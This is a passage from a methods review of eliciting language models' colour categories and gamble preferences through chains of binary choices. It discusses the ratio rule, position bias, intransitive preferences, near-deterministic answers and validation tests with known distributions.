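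The ratio rule is harder to judge. Before each word, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. With scores u_A and u_B and temperature T, the probability of "A" when the answer is "A" or "B" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/T)).

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that someone who adds independent Gumbel noise of scale T to each score and picks the higher total would choose in exactly this way. The same kind of noise produces the ratio rule in people.

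This doesn't prove that GPT-4 follows the ratio rule over colours, because the scores belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. It is always possible to find two strengths that fit the choice probability for a single pair of colours, but the ratio rule also requires each colour to keep the same strength whichever colour it appears with. If the strengths do stay the same, and the score gap is k times the log ratio of the two colours' typicality, the choice exponent γ is k/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 then gives γ = 1 only if k is also 1, which a model's training doesn't guarantee.

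Researchers can vary a language model's temperature, T, which they can't do with a person. Halving T should double γ and so halve the variance of samples from a bell-shaped category. If the variance changed by some other factor, either the ratio rule or the assumed shape would be wrong. Control over γ also makes tempering possible, which Sanborn and colleagues could only suggest for people.

### Position bias

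Language models often favour an option because of its label or position. Buchanan and Foster tested for this by offering the same investment as both A and B, in which case each letter should get half the probability. Their twelve models did worst on this test and on another that added a third option worse than the first two. Adding it should not change the relative odds of the first two, but it often did. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences varied. For a chain of choices, this would make the peaks of a category more trustworthy than its spread.

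Zhu and colleagues randomised the order of the two colours, so a bias towards "A" only flattens the samples, as side biases do in people, but the effect can be large. Suppose the score for "A" always gets a bonus of 2, so that the model picks "A" on 88% of trials when the colours are identical. Averaged over both orders, the model then chooses between similar colours as if γ had fallen from 1 to 0.42, and a chain with small steps makes a bell-shaped category look about 1.5 times too wide. The bias matters less when the colours are very different, so the exponent depends on how different they are, and no fixed set of strengths fits exactly.

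### Reading the probabilities directly

If a model's scores are available, a researcher can remove a constant position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds, which cancels the bonus for answering "A". The averaged log odds also make it easy to test the ratio rule with Luce's Product Rule, which requires the log odds for colour C over colour A to equal those for B over A plus those for C over B. Testing a few hundred sets of three colours would show how far the ratio rule fails and for which colours.

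The researcher has to leave out the probability that the model gives to tokens other than "A" and "B", but this may not matter much. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices between moral values are transitive, and the probabilities left out there never exceeded 0.074%.

If a model passed the test, its log odds for each colour against one fixed reference colour would directly give that colour's relative strength in the category, so no chain would be needed. Covering the centres of all 1,800 bins in both orders would take 3,600 questions per word, compared with 2,000 for the four MCMC chains. A chain would still be useful in larger spaces, but the computer could make the accept-or-reject decision itself, which would allow it to use the more efficient Metropolis rule and asymmetric proposals.

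Many companies don't release the scores, so researchers have to estimate the log odds from repeated answers. For an evenly balanced pair, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.2. Researchers also need repeated answers from models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning may settle the choice before the model writes "A" or "B". The probability of that last token then doesn't reflect how often the model would choose each colour.

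### Whether one set of strengths fits

Studies of newer models have tested whether their choices follow a single scale, though not for colours. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments with almost perfect consistency. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits models' forced choices by giving each option a strength with Gaussian noise, and reports that preferences become more transitive as models get larger.

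Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. They asked each model to compare every pair within four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in traffic dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair was presented in both orders and with four wordings. Under the ratio rule, if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, i must beat k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. This holds for any γ, and for any other model that adds independent noise of the same kind to fixed strengths.

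The models broke this requirement more often than chance allows, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No set of strengths can produce this circular preference. This is a serious concern for any study that assumes the ratio rule, but a statistically significant violation can still be too small to change a chain's samples much, and colours may be easier to rank consistently than people in a dilemma.

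Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. A chain would then behave as if several people were taking turns, one choice at a time, and it could settle on a compromise that ranks high in none of the orderings.

The evidence for several orderings is weaker than the evidence against a single one. A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better, but a mixture is more flexible, so it can also fit irregularities that have other causes. For city populations, the analysis estimated that OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of almost five orderings. Such a small model seems unlikely to have five coherent views about which cities are larger. The method also became less reliable at five orderings in tests with simulated data.

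### Answers that hardly vary

A model may give nearly the same answer every time, even at temperature 1. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how this can mislead researchers who use iterated learning. It reexamines a coin experiment from *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024). GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The computer then used the predicted share of heads to generate ten new flips for the next round. If GPT-4 draws each prediction from a Bayesian posterior, the predictions converge on its prior, or what it expects of a coin before seeing any flips. After 12 rounds, most of the 100 chains were close to all heads or all tails, as in similar experiments with people.

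Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model always predicts the share of heads it has just seen, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. Over the next rounds, the ten flips might by chance include eight heads, then nine, then ten. After ten heads the model predicts 100 in 100, and the chain stays at all heads from then on. A calculation in neither paper suggests that, from the starting shares Zhu and Griffiths used, about 60 to 70% of chains would be stuck at all heads or all tails after 12 rounds.

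In this case the final result depends on the starting point, whereas a true sampler's would not. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads. GPT-4o mini's results changed with that number almost exactly as the formula for a model without a prior predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and the two Claude models' distributions were centred on a fair coin. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their alternative explanation for its result is plausible but doesn't refute the first one. When the same models predicted how long a person would live, none of their final results depended on the starting point.

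Starting chains of binary choices from different colours is a weaker test, because if the category has only one peak, a deterministic model's chains all climb to it. The chains would agree and R̂ could look good, even though the samples would contain almost no information about the category's spread. The samples might even match the human colour data better than a correct sample would, because averaging also narrowed those data.

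The acceptance rate stays about the same after burn-in if a chain samples properly, but keeps falling if the chain only moves to better colours, because fewer and fewer proposals are better than the current one. Zhu and colleagues do not report acceptance rates for GPT-4.

### Choices between gambles

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), the same three researchers, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, later ran a longer chain with an open model. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct made 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. Each prompt contained only the current pair. Every new gamble came from a uniform distribution over all possible gambles, which keeps the proposals symmetric.

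With uniform proposals, a model that always picked the better gamble would accept a new one only about eight times in 3,000 choices. The published map of Gemma's preferences, which the researchers smoothed, shows gradual changes across the whole range of gambles, so Gemma's choices were probably not close to deterministic.

The researchers then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that tracked the recovered preferences. Adding this pattern made Gemma choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. These changes also affected how risky Gemma rated everyday acts such as cheating in an exam. This check, which is impossible with people, shows that the chain captured something that affects Gemma's behaviour. But it doesn't test the shape of the recovered distribution, since a map that only separated attractive gambles from unattractive ones might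 work as well. A pattern based on asking Gemma how much it would pay for each gamble also steered its choices.

Expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, two standard theories of human choice, both failed to reproduce the map. The researchers suggest that language models may need different theories. But the map would be misleading if Gemma's choices broke the ratio rule. The researchers could have checked the rule by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B", as they did in their steering tests, but they don't report doing so.

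### Tests with a known answer

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, extended the binary-choice method to descriptions with several parts, such as a cat's age, breed and coat. The computer proposes a new value for one part, and the model picks whichever of the current and new values is more plausible given the other parts. They state that the method needs the model's choice probabilities to match the Barker rule.

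They also propose a version for models whose answers hardly vary. The computer draws a random stake between $0 and $100 and asks the model whether it would bet that amount for a payout of $100 if the new value is more plausible than the old one. If the new value is three times as plausible, the model should accept any stake below $75. Because the stake is random, the model accepts the new value 75% of the time, as the Barker rule requires, even if it always gives the same answer to the same bet.

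Choi and colleagues tried this on distributions they could check, such as whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to accept or reject bets at random. A larger model that reasoned in writing did better by calculating the ratio of the two probabilities. It could calculate this ratio because the prompt named the distribution, but there is no formula for how typical a colour is of strawberries.

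A closer equivalent of the fish-farm experiments would put a hundred example colours from a known distribution in the prompt, under an invented name, and then run a chain of binary choices. If the distribution had two peaks of unequal height, the samples would show whether the chain reaches both, and the ratio of the peaks' heights in the samples would give an estimate of γ.
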